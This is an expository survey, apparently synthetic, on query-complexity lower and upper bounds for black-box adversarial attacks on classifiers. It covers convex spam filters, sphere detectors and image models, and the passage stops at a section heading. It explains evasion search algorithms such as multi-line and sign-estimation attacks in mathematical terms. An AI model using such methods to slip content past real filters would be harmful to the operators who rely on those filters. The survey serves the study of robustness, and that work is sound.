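# How many queries an attacker needs to find adversarial examples: information-theoretic lower bounds

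## What a lower bound on queries says and how one is proved

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. The picture is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the length of that list is the dimension, d. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, d = 3,072. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, d is 150,528 at 224 pixels a side and 268,203 at 299.

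An adversarial example is a version of a correctly classified input that the classifier gets wrong, even though a person would hardly notice the change. Formally, the size of the change must be at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts the coordinates that changed. The choice of norm matters a good deal in high dimension. For example, shifting every coordinate of a 299×299 color image from ImageNet by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of size 0.05 in ℓ∞ but about 26 in ℓ2.

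The boundary distance r is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines it for any of these norms. If the true label is the same at every point within ε of the input, an adversarial example exists exactly when r is at most ε.

How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on what the attacker can see. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send inputs and read the replies. A query is one input together with its reply, and q is the number of queries. A label reply gives only the predicted class, while a score reply also gives confidence numbers for the classes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial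 Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) allows the attacker only the top label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) assumes score replies and treats the attack as an attempt to reduce the score margin γ, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier is wrong once γ falls below zero, and an attacker with label replies learns only whether γ has fallen below zero.

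Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how this difference affects the number of queries in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They attacked a single ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, aiming each time for a randomly chosen wrong label. Their attack took a median of 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. One commercial image service charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so a million would have cost about $2,400.

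The query complexity of an attack is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can reach a stated goal with a stated probability. Any attack that provably works gives an upper bound on this number. Experiments like the one above give informal evidence of an upper bound, and the number of queries they need has fallen steadily. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. A lower bound must hold for every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of, so it cannot be established by failed attacks, however many there are. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs, with spam filters in mind. They showed that for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, an attacker can find a nearly optimal evasion with a number of queries polynomial in the size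 of the problem.

### The choices that fix what a bound means

Two theorems can both give "at least d queries" and mean quite different things, because their authors have set up different attack problems.

Every lower bound on queries assumes that the attacker lacks some information about the classifier. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020), the attacker knows the distribution of inputs, the true label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or any random bits that the algorithm used. If the algorithm uses no randomness, an attacker who also has the sample can train an identical copy and needs no queries. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), the attacker knows the family to which the classifier belongs but not which member it is. Relying on missing information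 is a practical weakness, because adversarial examples made on one model often fool another (this is called transfer), and an attacker who can train a similar model may already have much of that information.

Query bounds also depend on which points the attacker may query. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker query any point in feature space, although a real spammer has to write actual emails and cannot always produce one with the desired features. A lower bound proved under this assumption still holds for real attackers, because an attacker with fewer options needs at least as many queries. An upper bound may not hold, because the efficient attack may require queries that a real attacker cannot make.

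An attacker may want to fool the classifier on one particular input or across a whole population. The error region is the set of inputs the classifier mislabels. The ordinary error rate δ is the fraction of unaltered inputs in that region, and the adversarial risk η is the fraction of inputs for which an adversarial example exists within the budget. In Głuch and Urbanke's setup, the attacker makes all the queries first and then commits to a rule that moves each input by at most ε. For 99% of training samples, the rule must move at least η/2 of the population into the error region, which is a fifth of all inputs if η is 0.4. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), instead count queries as a function of how many inputs the attacker has to handle, and they study a "perfect" attacker who finds an adversarial example wherever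 there is one. A population bound gives little protection to any single image. If the boundary near one input reveals nothing about the boundary elsewhere, an attacker may need thousands of queries to fool the classifier on half the population but only ten for each image.

It also matters whether any adversarial example will do or whether the attacker needs one whose size is close to the boundary distance r, as Nelson and colleagues require. If any example will do, the attacker is finished once a query lands on a misclassified point. Otherwise, the attacker may need more queries to find an example of the required size.

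Finally, a lower bound may concern a worst-case classifier or a randomly drawn one. A worst-case bound shows that for each attacker, some classifier, perhaps a very odd one, forces many queries. A bound for random classifiers fixes one distribution in advance and shows that every attacker with few queries usually fails against a draw from it. This result is stronger. It implies a worst-case bound even for attackers who flip coins, because an attacker must fail against some particular classifier at least as often as it fails on average over the draw. The theorem's practical value often depends on whether the distribution resembles the classifiers that real training produces.

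### Two classifiers with the same replies

One way to prove a lower bound is to find two classifiers that the attacker cannot tell apart, such that no single point fools both. Suppose an image has one coordinate, equal to 0, and the attacker's budget lets it change that coordinate by at most 1. Classifier A errs only between 0.9 and 1, and classifier B errs only between −1 and −0.9. If all the attacker's queries fall between −0.9 and 0.9, both classifiers give the same replies. Any point the attacker then submits, however it is chosen, fails against at least one of them.

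Repeating this argument over several queries gives a larger lower bound. Suppose the classifier is right out to some unknown distance r, which is at most 16, and wrong from there on. The attacker must name a misclassified point no farther out than r + 1. The prover answers each query so that r could still lie anywhere in the longer of the two remaining intervals. After three queries, an interval of length 2 or more remains. A classifier with r just past the near end of this interval and another with r at the far end are both consistent with every answer, but no point is acceptable for both. Three queries are therefore too few, while four are enough if the attacker halves the interval each time.

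This is one half of the lower-bound proof in Nelson and colleagues, who call the unhelpful opponent a "malicious classifier". An attacker who uses no randomness follows a fixed procedure, so the prover can work through the whole exchange beforehand and then write down an ordinary, unchanging classifier that gives exactly those replies. The proof therefore doesn't need a classifier that sets its boundary as it answers queries, which no deployed classifier does. The resulting bound is for the worst case.

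### Counting the possible replies

The next method counts the attacker's possible outputs and needs no carefully chosen pair. Suppose the target is one of 1,024 equally likely classifiers, and no perturbation works against two of them. The attacker's procedure can be drawn as a tree, with a query at each fork, a branch for each reply, and the attacker's final perturbation at each tip. If every reply is yes or no, q queries lead to at most 2^q tips. Beating all 1,024 classifiers takes 1,024 different perturbations, and therefore at least 10 queries. Beating half of them takes 512 perturbations and at least 9 queries.

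In general, let p be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single answer defeats. A tree with 2^q tips defeats a share of at most 2^q · p, so an attacker who succeeds with probability s needs

q ≥ log₂(s/p).

Głuch and Urbanke prove a bound of this form using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With this approach, they only need to show that each fixed perturbation rarely works, without analysing the attacker's strategy.

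Richer replies weaken the bound. If a reply can carry b bits, the tree has up to 2^(bq) tips and the bound shrinks by a factor of b. A label from a list of ten carries about 3.3 bits. Three such replies allow only 1,000 outcomes, so the toy problem now needs 4 queries instead of 10. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) give a larger case in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. The attacker wants to recover d hidden plus and minus signs, and each reply gives the number of signs that the current guess has wrong, from 0 to d. Each reply therefore carries at most log₂(d + 1) bits, so at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries are necessary, a result they credit to Vaishampayan. For d = 268,203, the bound is roughly 14,900 queries.

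When replies are scores, the counting method can give a very weak bound. If a classifier returns a 32-bit score for each of 1,000 classes, one reply can hold 32,000 bits, so counting alone cannot rule out recovering all 268,203 signs in nine queries, though such an attack may not exist. The bound is weak because b measures the capacity of a reply, and most of that capacity may have nothing to do with the secret. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) replaces b with the information a reply carries about the hidden target, and shows that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to it, even when the attacker chooses each query based on all earlier replies.

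### Searching where every miss looks the same

A yes-or-no reply carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. In a variant of the earlier example, the 1,024 possibilities are cells that divide up the inputs within the budget, and the classifier is wrong in exactly one cell, chosen at random. Each query can test only one cell, so the first reply is almost certain to be the correct label and carries about a hundredth of a bit on average.

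A direct argument gives a stronger bound here than counting tips. Every miss returns the same reply, so until the first hit the attacker learns only that there has been no hit, and could have fixed the whole list of queries in advance. A list of q cells contains the right one with probability at most q/1,024, and the final answer serves as one more guess, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/1,024. An even chance of success therefore takes at least 511 queries, while counting tips gave a lower bound of only 9. If the error region is random and covers each fixed point with probability at most p, the same reasoning limits the attacker's chance of success to (q + 1) · p.

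In an early example from Lowd and Meek, inputs are lists of d yes-or-no features, and the classifier labels only two of the 2^d possible inputs as harmless. The attacker starts with one of these and wants to find the other, which it would rather use. They observe that the only ways to find it are "a lucky guess or an exponential brute-force search". There are about a million candidates with 20 features and about 10^236 with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

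With 2^d possibilities, counting gives a lower bound of about d queries, while this method gives about 2^d, so it is the natural way to prove exponential bounds. However, it relies on the strong assumption that all queries that miss the error region get the same reply. If the score margin shrinks as queries get closer to the region, the attacker can use the scores to move toward it, and the argument fails. The method suits settings where the replies are only labels, or where the scores stay flat until the region begins.

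### Information and computing time

All three arguments count replies and put no limit on the attacker's computation between them. The resulting bounds are information-theoretic, meaning they hold even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

Computational bounds concern running time rather than queries, so an attack can be computationally hard even if it needs no queries. Marro and Lombardi prove that, even given a complete description of a ReLU network (a common type of neural network whose units replace negative numbers with zero), deciding whether an adversarial example exists within the budget is NP-complete. Such networks can compute any Boolean formula, so a fast method that worked on all of them would also solve every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. An attacker with unlimited computing power could still solve the problem. A lower bound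 on queries would not hinder someone who had stolen the network's weights.

Finding adversarial examples can also be hard in the worst case but easy in practice. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof without regard to how likely such networks are to arise naturally. Their experiments ran a pool of seven standard attacks, which is not guaranteed to find the optimum, on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks overestimated the true distance to the decision boundary by only 2 to 5% on average. Likewise, a query bound proved for a specially constructed classifier may not hold for trained ones.

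## Convex classifiers: exponential cost of the smallest change

Suppose a spammer has written a message that a filter flags, and wants to get it through with as little rewriting as possible. Lowd and Meek showed how to do this against linear classifiers. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies a larger family: two-label classifiers for which the points with one of the labels form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex and a ring is not. This conference paper deals mainly with changes measured in the ℓ1 norm. The longer version adds the other norms, and for some of those the problem becomes exponentially harder.

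Convex classifiers include linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, some quadratic classifiers, and any classifier that has an intersection of half-spaces as one of its classes (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary). Deep networks are generally not convex classifiers.

The attacker starts from a flagged point, knows one point that the filter accepts, and may query any point. Each query returns a label. The smallest successful change has size r, the boundary distance, and the attacker must find an accepted point within (1 + τ)r of the start. With τ = 0.1, the change may be at most 10% larger than necessary.

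Even with only one direction to search, this takes some queries. Let a be a distance within which the attacker knows that the filter flags everything, and let b be the distance to the accepted point it already has, so that r lies between a and b. The attacker queries at the geometric mean √(ab), replaces a or b according to the reply, and stops once b/a is at most 1 + τ. The number of steps is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(b/a) / log₂(1 + τ) )⌉.

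If b is 1,024 times a and τ = 0.1, then L = 7. Reducing τ to 10⁻⁶ raises L only to 23.

### Testing the corners

When the flagged class is the convex one, the attacker starts inside it and looks for the nearest point outside. Under ℓ1 cost, the points within C of the start form a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. In d dimensions the shape has 2d corners, each reached by raising or lowering one feature by C. Every other point in the shape is a weighted average of the corners. So if the filter flags every corner, it must also flag the rest of the shape, because the flagged class is convex, and r is at least C. If it accepts any corner, the attacker has a successful change of size C.

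Multi-line search, the basic algorithm of Nelson and colleagues, runs the binary search on C and queries the corners at each step, which takes at most 2dL queries. Once one corner at distance C gets through, the attacker can skip the remaining corners at that distance. The attacker can also permanently drop any direction in which the filter flagged the corner at C, because the search now moves to distances below C, where convexity guarantees that the filter would flag the corners in that direction too. The algorithm returns a point that differs from the original message in exactly one feature. The same method works if changes to some features are weighted more heavily than others, such as changes to the link that a spam message exists to deliver.

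The number of queries that pruning saves depends on the shape of the flagged region. If the region is roughly round, the filter tends to give the same reply for all the corners at a given distance, so the search drops no directions. Each step then takes one query if the filter accepts the corners and the full 2d if it flags them. Searching each direction to the end before starting the next works well on round regions but badly on elongated ones.

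The K-step version mixes the two strategies. In each round, the attacker picks one remaining direction and takes K binary-search steps along it alone. These steps find a distance B at which the filter still flags that direction, and a somewhat larger distance at which it does not. The attacker then queries the other remaining directions at distance B. If the filter flags all of them, B becomes the new lower limit on r, and the round has completed K steps of the search. If the filter accepts one of them, B becomes the new upper limit, and the attacker drops the direction just searched.

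At most ⌈L/K⌉ rounds achieve K steps, and each uses roughly K + 2d queries. Fewer than 2d rounds remove directions, and each of these uses K queries plus one for every direction removed. With K = ⌈√L⌉, the total is O(L + √L·d) queries.

The K-step version has a better guarantee than the plain search only when the attacker wants high precision. For 784 features and L = 7, the guarantee is about 11,000 queries for both. For L = 23, it is about 17,300 queries for the K-step version and about 36,100 for the plain search.

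No attacker can do much better than this, because in the worst case every algorithm needs at least max(d, L) queries. The L comes from the halving argument of the previous section, and the d comes from a pair of classifiers that an attacker with fewer than d queries cannot tell apart. Classifier A flags everything closer than b to the starting point. If the attacker has made fewer than d queries against A, the starting point and the flagged queries all lie in a flat, lower-dimensional slice of the space. Classifier B flags only the convex hull (the smallest convex set) containing those flagged queries and all points within distance a of the starting point. B gives the same reply as A to every query, but in some direction out of the slice its flagged region reaches no farther than a. If b/a exceeds 1 + τ, a near-minimal change under B must be smaller than b, while every successful change under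 A has size at least b, so no single answer is right for both.

For 784 features and L = 7, the query complexity of near-minimal evasion under ℓ1 cost therefore lies between 784 and about 11,000. The attacker needs so few queries because it never has to learn the boundary. Reconstructing a convex region from label replies can take exponentially many queries, a result Nelson and colleagues credit to Rademacher and Goyal, but multi-line search leaves most of the region unexplored.

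### Straight-line distance

Under ℓ2 cost, the points at most C away from the start form a ball, which has no corners. If the attacker queries the same 2d single-feature changes at distance C and the filter flags them all, convexity only vouches for the ball of radius C/√d that fits between them. For d = 100, that leaves a tenfold uncertainty about r. To narrow it the attacker has to try other directions, and there are a great many of those. Nelson and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least

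((1 + τ)² / ((1 + τ)² − 1))^((d−2)/2)

queries in the worst case, again provided that b/a exceeds 1 + τ.

The proof uses another pair of classifiers. Classifier A flags exactly the points less than b from the attacker's starting point, so its flagged region is a ball and r = b. The proof then moves each query that A flagged straight outward to the surface of the ball. This can only enlarge the region that must be flagged because of convexity, so it favours the attacker.

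Suppose that some point y on the surface is more than an angle φ away from every pushed-out query, as seen from the centre. A flat cut at distance b·cos φ from the centre then slices off a cap around y that contains none of these queries. Classifier B flags only the convex hull of the pushed-out queries and the small region within distance a, so it agrees with A on every query. Everything B flags lies on the near side of the cut, so B accepts points at distance b·cos φ. If cos φ = 1/(1 + τ), a near-minimal answer for B must be closer than b. A accepts nothing closer than b, so any answer the attacker submits is wrong for one of the two classifiers.

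To rule out every such B, the attacker needs enough queries for the caps of half-angle φ around them to cover the whole surface. In three dimensions, a cap of half-angle 60° covers a quarter of the sphere, so a few queries are enough. In d dimensions, a cap covers at most (sin φ)^(d−2) of the surface, by an estimate based on Wyner's 1965 work on error-correcting codes. The attacker therefore needs at least (1/sin φ)^(d−2) queries. Substituting sin² φ = 1 − 1/(1 + τ)² gives the bound above.

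For d = 100 and τ = 0.1, φ is about 25° and the bound is (1.21/0.21)^49, or about 10^37 queries. If the attacker may use up to twice the smallest change (τ = 1), φ is 60° and the bound is (4/3)^49, or about 1.3 million queries. The table gives a few more cases, including the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Allowed change, as a multiple of r | Least number of queries, d = 100 | Least number of queries, d = 3,072 |
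|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^1167 |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 6 × 10^191 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 million |
| 55.4 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is the point where τ reaches √d − 1 for d = 3,072. For d = 100 this happens at 10 times the smallest change. At τ = √d − 1 the formula gives (d/(d−1))^((d−2)/2), which never exceeds √e, about 1.65, for any d. This agrees with the multi-line search, whose 2d directions determine r to within a factor of √d. The exponential bound stops mattering earlier, when it falls below the d queries that the attacker needs anyway. This happens at about 3.3 times the smallest change for d = 100 and about 14 times for d = 3,072.

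Against classifier A, the accepted point the attacker starts with is already at distance b, so it is the best possible answer, and the attacker could submit it without making any queries. The 10^37 queries are needed only to establish that no accepted point is closer.

The attacker does worse against a slightly different classifier, a ball with one cap sliced off in a random direction. Each query has a chance of at most (sin φ)^(d−2) of landing in the missing cap, and every miss gets the reply that the full ball would give. By the argument for identical misses in the previous section, even a randomized attacker will almost certainly fail to find the smaller change that the missing cap allows. It still has an adversarial example, but one whose change is more than 1 + τ times larger than necessary. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's purpose. The next section takes up the different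 task of an attacker who only needs to keep the change within a fixed limit.

### Other norms

Nelson and colleagues show that for every ℓp norm with p greater than 1, not just ℓ2, the attacker needs at least α^d queries, where α is greater than 1 and depends on p and τ. This result requires τ to be below 2^((p−1)/p) − 1, or below 1 for ℓ∞, which is a narrower range than the ℓ2 result covers.

The proof groups queries by which of the d features they raise and which they lower, giving 2^d possible sign patterns. When the filter flags a query, the proof assumes the attacker also learns that the filter flags every point closer than b with the same pattern. This is more information than the query provides. Even so, if some pattern differs in at least K places from every pattern the attacker has tried, a hyperplane separates the far end of that pattern's region from all the points the attacker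 knows are flagged. In that case, r could be as small as b·((d−K)/d)^((p−1)/p). To rule this out, the attacker has to try enough patterns that each of the 2^d differs from a tried one in fewer than K places.

For ℓ∞, the norm in which Ilyas and colleagues set their budget, the bound is 2^(d(1−H(τ/(1+τ)))), where H is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with the given probability. For d = 100 and τ = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10^16 queries. The bound weakens quickly as τ grows, falling below 300 at τ = 0.5. Multi-line search with single-feature changes is efficient for ℓ∞ only when τ exceeds d − 1, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists for τ between 1 and d − 1.

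At p = 1 the exponent (p−1)/p is zero, so an untried pattern no longer allows r to shrink and the argument fails. It has to fail there, because the attacker can use the 2d corners of the ℓ1 shape. The same corners work for p below 1, because the set of points within a given cost fits inside the ℓ1 shape and shares its corners.

### Breaking into a convex class

So far the attacker has started inside the convex class and tried to get out. With many of the detectors in the family, the attacker starts outside the convex class and tries to get in by the shortest route. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere is one example. Getting in is generally easier, because minimising distance over a convex set is a standard problem with fast algorithms, whereas minimising it over everything outside a convex set is hard in general.

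The attacker still has no description of the set, and the corner test no longer works because the accepted region can extend through a face of the ℓ1 shape without touching any corner. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala to decide whether the accepted region comes within a given distance C of the starting point.

The algorithm draws random points from the accepted region by a random walk. At each step it picks a random direction and jumps to a random accepted point along that line, using queries to find where the region ends. After about d³ steps the position is close to uniformly random, provided the region is not too elongated. A preliminary stage of about d⁴ queries ensures this condition holds. If any of the random points is within C, the search has succeeded. If not, the attacker averages the points to find a central one, then cuts the region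 with a plane through it, chosen so that everything within C lies on one side. The attacker discards the other side. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. After a number of cuts roughly proportional to d, so little volume remains that the attacker can conclude that the accepted region very probably does not come within C.

Each of the roughly d rounds uses about d random points, and each point takes about d³ steps, so the total is about d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method works for every ℓp norm with p at least 1. For p = 1, an attacker who does not know which of the two classes is convex can run both searches.

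A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d⁵ is 10^10 for d = 100 and almost 3 × 10^17 for a CIFAR-10 image, far more queries than anyone could send to a real system. However, d⁵ is only an upper bound, whereas the 10^37 figure for escaping a convex class is a lower bound.

### Attackers who must never miss

The perfect attacker in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* may use any change within the budget, but must not miss a single vulnerable input in a set of n. Each query again returns one label. The attacker is "efficient" if the total number of queries for all n inputs grows in proportion to n, so that each input needs a constant number on average. It is "proper" if it only queries points within the budget of at least one of the inputs.

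This standard is close to the one for near-minimal evasion. An attacker who can always get within a factor of 1 + τ of the smallest change will find an adversarial example whenever the boundary distance r is at most ε/(1 + τ). It can miss only inputs with r between ε/(1 + τ) and ε. A perfect attacker must also find adversarial examples for those inputs, which can take a very large number of queries.

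Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner analyse it with witness sets. A witness set for an input is a set of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in the family, whether the input has an adversarial example. For linear classifiers in the plane and an ℓ1 budget of 1, the permitted changes form a diamond. A straight boundary that cuts the diamond must separate at least one of the four corners from the centre, so the corners and the centre form a witness set, for the same reason that multi-line search works. A third party could use this set to estimate the adversarial risk of a black-box classifier with five queries per sampled input.

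If the budget is 1 in ℓ2, the diamond becomes a disc and no finite number of queries is enough, even for linear classifiers in two dimensions. Whatever the certifier asks, a responder can answer so that two boundaries remain possible, one that just cuts the disc and one that just misses it. The proof covers deterministic certifiers and leaves the randomised case open. A perfect attacker could also act as a certifier by reporting which inputs it managed to attack, so no deterministic perfect attacker with a bounded number of queries exists for this family.

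The difficulty comes entirely from borderline cases. If the certifier may answer either way when the boundary is at a distance between 1 and 1 + τ from the input, it can query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of those radii around the input. The number of corners grows as 1/√τ, and 23 are enough for τ = 0.01. In d dimensions, the polygon becomes a many-sided solid between two spheres, and the covering argument for ℓ2 shows that the number of corners grows exponentially with d. An attacker against linear classifiers can avoid needing exponentially many queries by choosing each one based on earlier replies, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does.

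A tolerance does not always help. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner also consider classifiers that give one label to a single point of the plane and the other label to every other point. The special point could be anywhere, so no finite number of queries can determine whether it lies within the budget.

They also connect perfect attackers with the amount of data needed to train a robust classifier. Suppose a family has a perfect, proper and efficient attacker, some classifier in it makes no errors even under attack, and the family is "properly compressible", a technical condition that many natural families meet. Then about t·log² t training examples are enough to learn a robust classifier, where t is the family's VC dimension (the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way) divided by the square of the permitted error. The best general guarantee can be exponential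 in the VC dimension.

In the proof, the learner runs the attack on its own training data. It adds all the points that the attacker would query to the training inputs and labels them correctly. If a classifier in the family agrees with the correct labels on this enlarged set, the attacker would receive the same replies from it as from the correct classifier, and would return the same answers. Since a perfect attacker is never wrong, the two classifiers must be vulnerable on exactly the same training inputs. Robust learning thus reduces to ordinary learning on a data set larger by a constant factor.

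The contrapositive of the theorem is a kind of lower bound on queries. If a family needs far more data than this for robust learning, then it has no perfect, proper and efficient attacker. The paper says that finding adversarial examples in such a case "is going to be hard", which seems too strong. The theorem does not rule out an attacker who succeeds on 99% of the vulnerable inputs, or one whose number of queries per input grows slowly with n, and either would be enough to break a deployed system.

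### When the learner asks the queries

Some results on robust learning count a different kind of query, which the defender uses to learn true labels rather than the attacker to probe the classifier. In learning theory, a membership query gives the learner the true label of any point it chooses. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes a local variant that only allows points close to the training examples.

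*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that local queries can be of little help. The learner must learn a conjunction over yes-or-no features, which is a rule such as "feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent" that holds only if every condition does. If all inputs are equally likely and an attacker may flip up to ε features, the learner needs at least 2^ε random examples and 2^(ε−1) local queries. When the attacker may flip up to 20 features, that is about a million examples and half a million queries.

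The hard cases are rules with 2ε conditions. A random input almost never meets all of them, so the learner is likely to see only inputs labelled "no" and cannot tell which rule is true. But a random input violates only about half of the conditions, so about half of all inputs are within ε flips of satisfying the rule. The attacker can exploit the learner's ignorance on those inputs.

Gourdeau then gives the learner a much stronger tool, the local equivalence query. The learner submits a whole classifier and one training input, and either learns that the classifier is correct everywhere within a given radius of the input or receives a point where it is wrong. One such query is equivalent to a complete and perfect attack by someone who knows the correct labels, so counts of these queries are not comparable with counts of label queries. If the radius is smaller than the attacker's budget, robust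 learning without assumptions about the distribution remains impossible for conjunctions and many other families. If the radius equals the budget, conjunctions become learnable with a number of examples and queries roughly proportional to the number of features.

For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, however, the number of local equivalence queries is unbounded. Suppose there is a single feature, and the true label changes at some unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever threshold the learner proposes, there can be a counterexample between it and the true threshold. Each correction still leaves an interval of possible thresholds, so the corrections may never end. As with certifying half-planes under ℓ2, the number of queries is infinite because the boundary may run arbitrarily close to the point in question. The unbounded number of equivalence queries does not show that an attacker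 needs unboundedly many label replies to fool a linear classifier.

The number of queries becomes finite if precision is limited. Gourdeau requires each counterexample to be surrounded by a ball of some radius s in which the proposed classifier is always wrong and neither its labels nor the true labels change. For a single threshold between 0 and 1, with s = 1/1,024, a learner that always predicts as well as possible then receives at most nine counterexamples. For linear classifiers in any dimension, if all inputs and their permitted changes lie within distance M of the origin, the classical analysis of the perceptron algorithm gives a bound of M²/s² queries per training example, which is 10,000 when M = 10 and s = 0.1.

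## A hidden adversarial region: how dimension and margin enter

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget ε succeeds by finding any misclassified point within ε, so the bounds for near-minimal evasion do not apply directly. But the geometry behind those bounds still applies, and it gives formulas in which the number of queries depends only on the dimension and a single ratio.

In a very simple error region, the classifier is wrong on every point that lies at least r from the image along one direction, chosen uniformly at random. The boundary is flat, and its nearest point is at ℓ2 distance r < ε from the image. The attacker knows everything except the direction, receives only labels, and for now may query only points within the budget.

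### Guessing the direction

A move of length ε crosses the boundary if the cosine of its angle to the hidden direction is at least r/ε, so a shorter move must point closer to that direction. The moves of length ε that cross the boundary end in a cap on the sphere of radius ε around the image, so the attacker's chance of success with one query is at most the fraction of the sphere that the cap covers.

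To estimate this share, join every point of the cap to the image with a straight line. The resulting cone fills the same share of the ball as the cap fills of the sphere. If r is below about 0.7ε, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(ε² − r²) around the nearest boundary point. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the cap covers at most

(1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−d r²/2ε²)

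of the sphere. A similar argument gives the same exponential bound for larger r.

All misses return the correct label, so the earlier argument for identical misses applies. If the final answer counts as a query, an attacker with q queries succeeds with probability at most q · exp(−d r²/2ε²). The table gives the number of queries at which this bound reaches 1. An attacker needs at least half that many for an even chance of success.

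| r/ε | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 10^13 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 47 | 5 × 10^81 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 4.7 million | 7 × 10^326 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10^42 | 6 × 10^166 | 5 × 10^8171 |

These figures are underestimates. For CIFAR-10 and r/ε = 0.1, the cap actually covers about one part in 72 million, so an attacker who tries random directions needs about 72 million queries on average. For r/ε = 0.5, the figure here is e^384, or 6 × 10^166, while the figure for convex classifiers was 6 × 10^191. Both describe the same 60° cap, and the figure here is smaller only because the exponential formula is a looser estimate.

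The bound depends on how r, the distance to the boundary, compares with ε/√d. For CIFAR-10, ε/√d is 1.8% of the perturbation budget ε. If the boundary is that close, a random move of length ε crosses it about one time in six, so the bound is useless. At five or six times that distance, the attacker needs millions of queries.

Searching in fewer dimensions does not help. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that restricting an attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace increases the distance to a flat boundary from r to about r√(d/m). Putting m and the new distance into the exponent gives m · (r²d/m)/2ε² = d r²/2ε², the same as before, because the greater distance offsets the lower dimension.

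### Queries outside the budget

The exponential query counts depend heavily on the rule that keeps queries within the budget. A straight line through the image in a random direction must cross a flat boundary unless the two are parallel. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random line and a fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, so the crossing is at a distance of order r√d. For CIFAR-10 the median is about 82r. If r is 0.1ε, that is about eight times the budget, too far for the confined attacker to query.

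An attacker who may query anywhere can find these crossings by binary search. In the plane, as Głuch and Urbanke point out, two searches locate two points on the boundary line, which are enough to determine it. In d dimensions, the attacker searches along each coordinate axis. If the hidden direction has components u₁, …, u_d, the crossing on axis i is at signed distance r/uᵢ, so the reciprocals of these distances give the direction. An accuracy of about 1% takes a dozen queries per axis, or about 37,000 queries for CIFAR-10.

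An attacker that only has to stay within the budget needs a much less precise estimate of the hidden direction. From one query far out along an axis, it learns whether the hidden direction points up or down that axis. After n such queries, the attacker moves by ε along the diagonal that combines the n signs. This moves it about 0.8ε√(n/d) towards the boundary on average, so it crosses once n is about 1.6 · d r²/ε². Allowing for bad luck, about 80 queries are enough for CIFAR-10 when r/ε = 0.1, and about 1,400 when r/ε = 0.5. The confined attacker needed millions in the first case and more than 10^166 in the second.

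The counting argument shows that 1,400 queries is not far from the minimum. When r/ε = 0.5, any fixed perturbation works for at most a fraction (3/4)^1,536 of the possible directions, and each query returns a one-bit label, so a 50% chance of success takes at least 637 queries. The lower and upper bounds are both roughly proportional to d r²/ε². If the attacker can only query points within the perturbation budget, the number of queries instead grows exponentially in that quantity. Głuch and Urbanke likewise find that order d queries are necessary and sufficient for a randomly rotated cap-shaped error region.

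Going "far out" raises two practical problems. First, the attacker may not know the scale of r. It can find this quickly by squaring the distance after each failed attempt, as Nelson and colleagues do when the attacker has no accepted point to start from. Five attempts take it from 2 units to 65,536. Second, colour values have a limited range, so the attacker cannot change a single one by a large amount. Instead of moving along the axes, it can use mutually perpendicular patterns that raise or lower every value by the same amount. With r = 0.05, the attacker typically reaches the boundary along such a pattern when each value has changed by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

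Real attacks use points outside the budget. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues starts from an image of the target class, which may look nothing like the original, and moves towards the original while keeping the target label.

### Errors in a pocket

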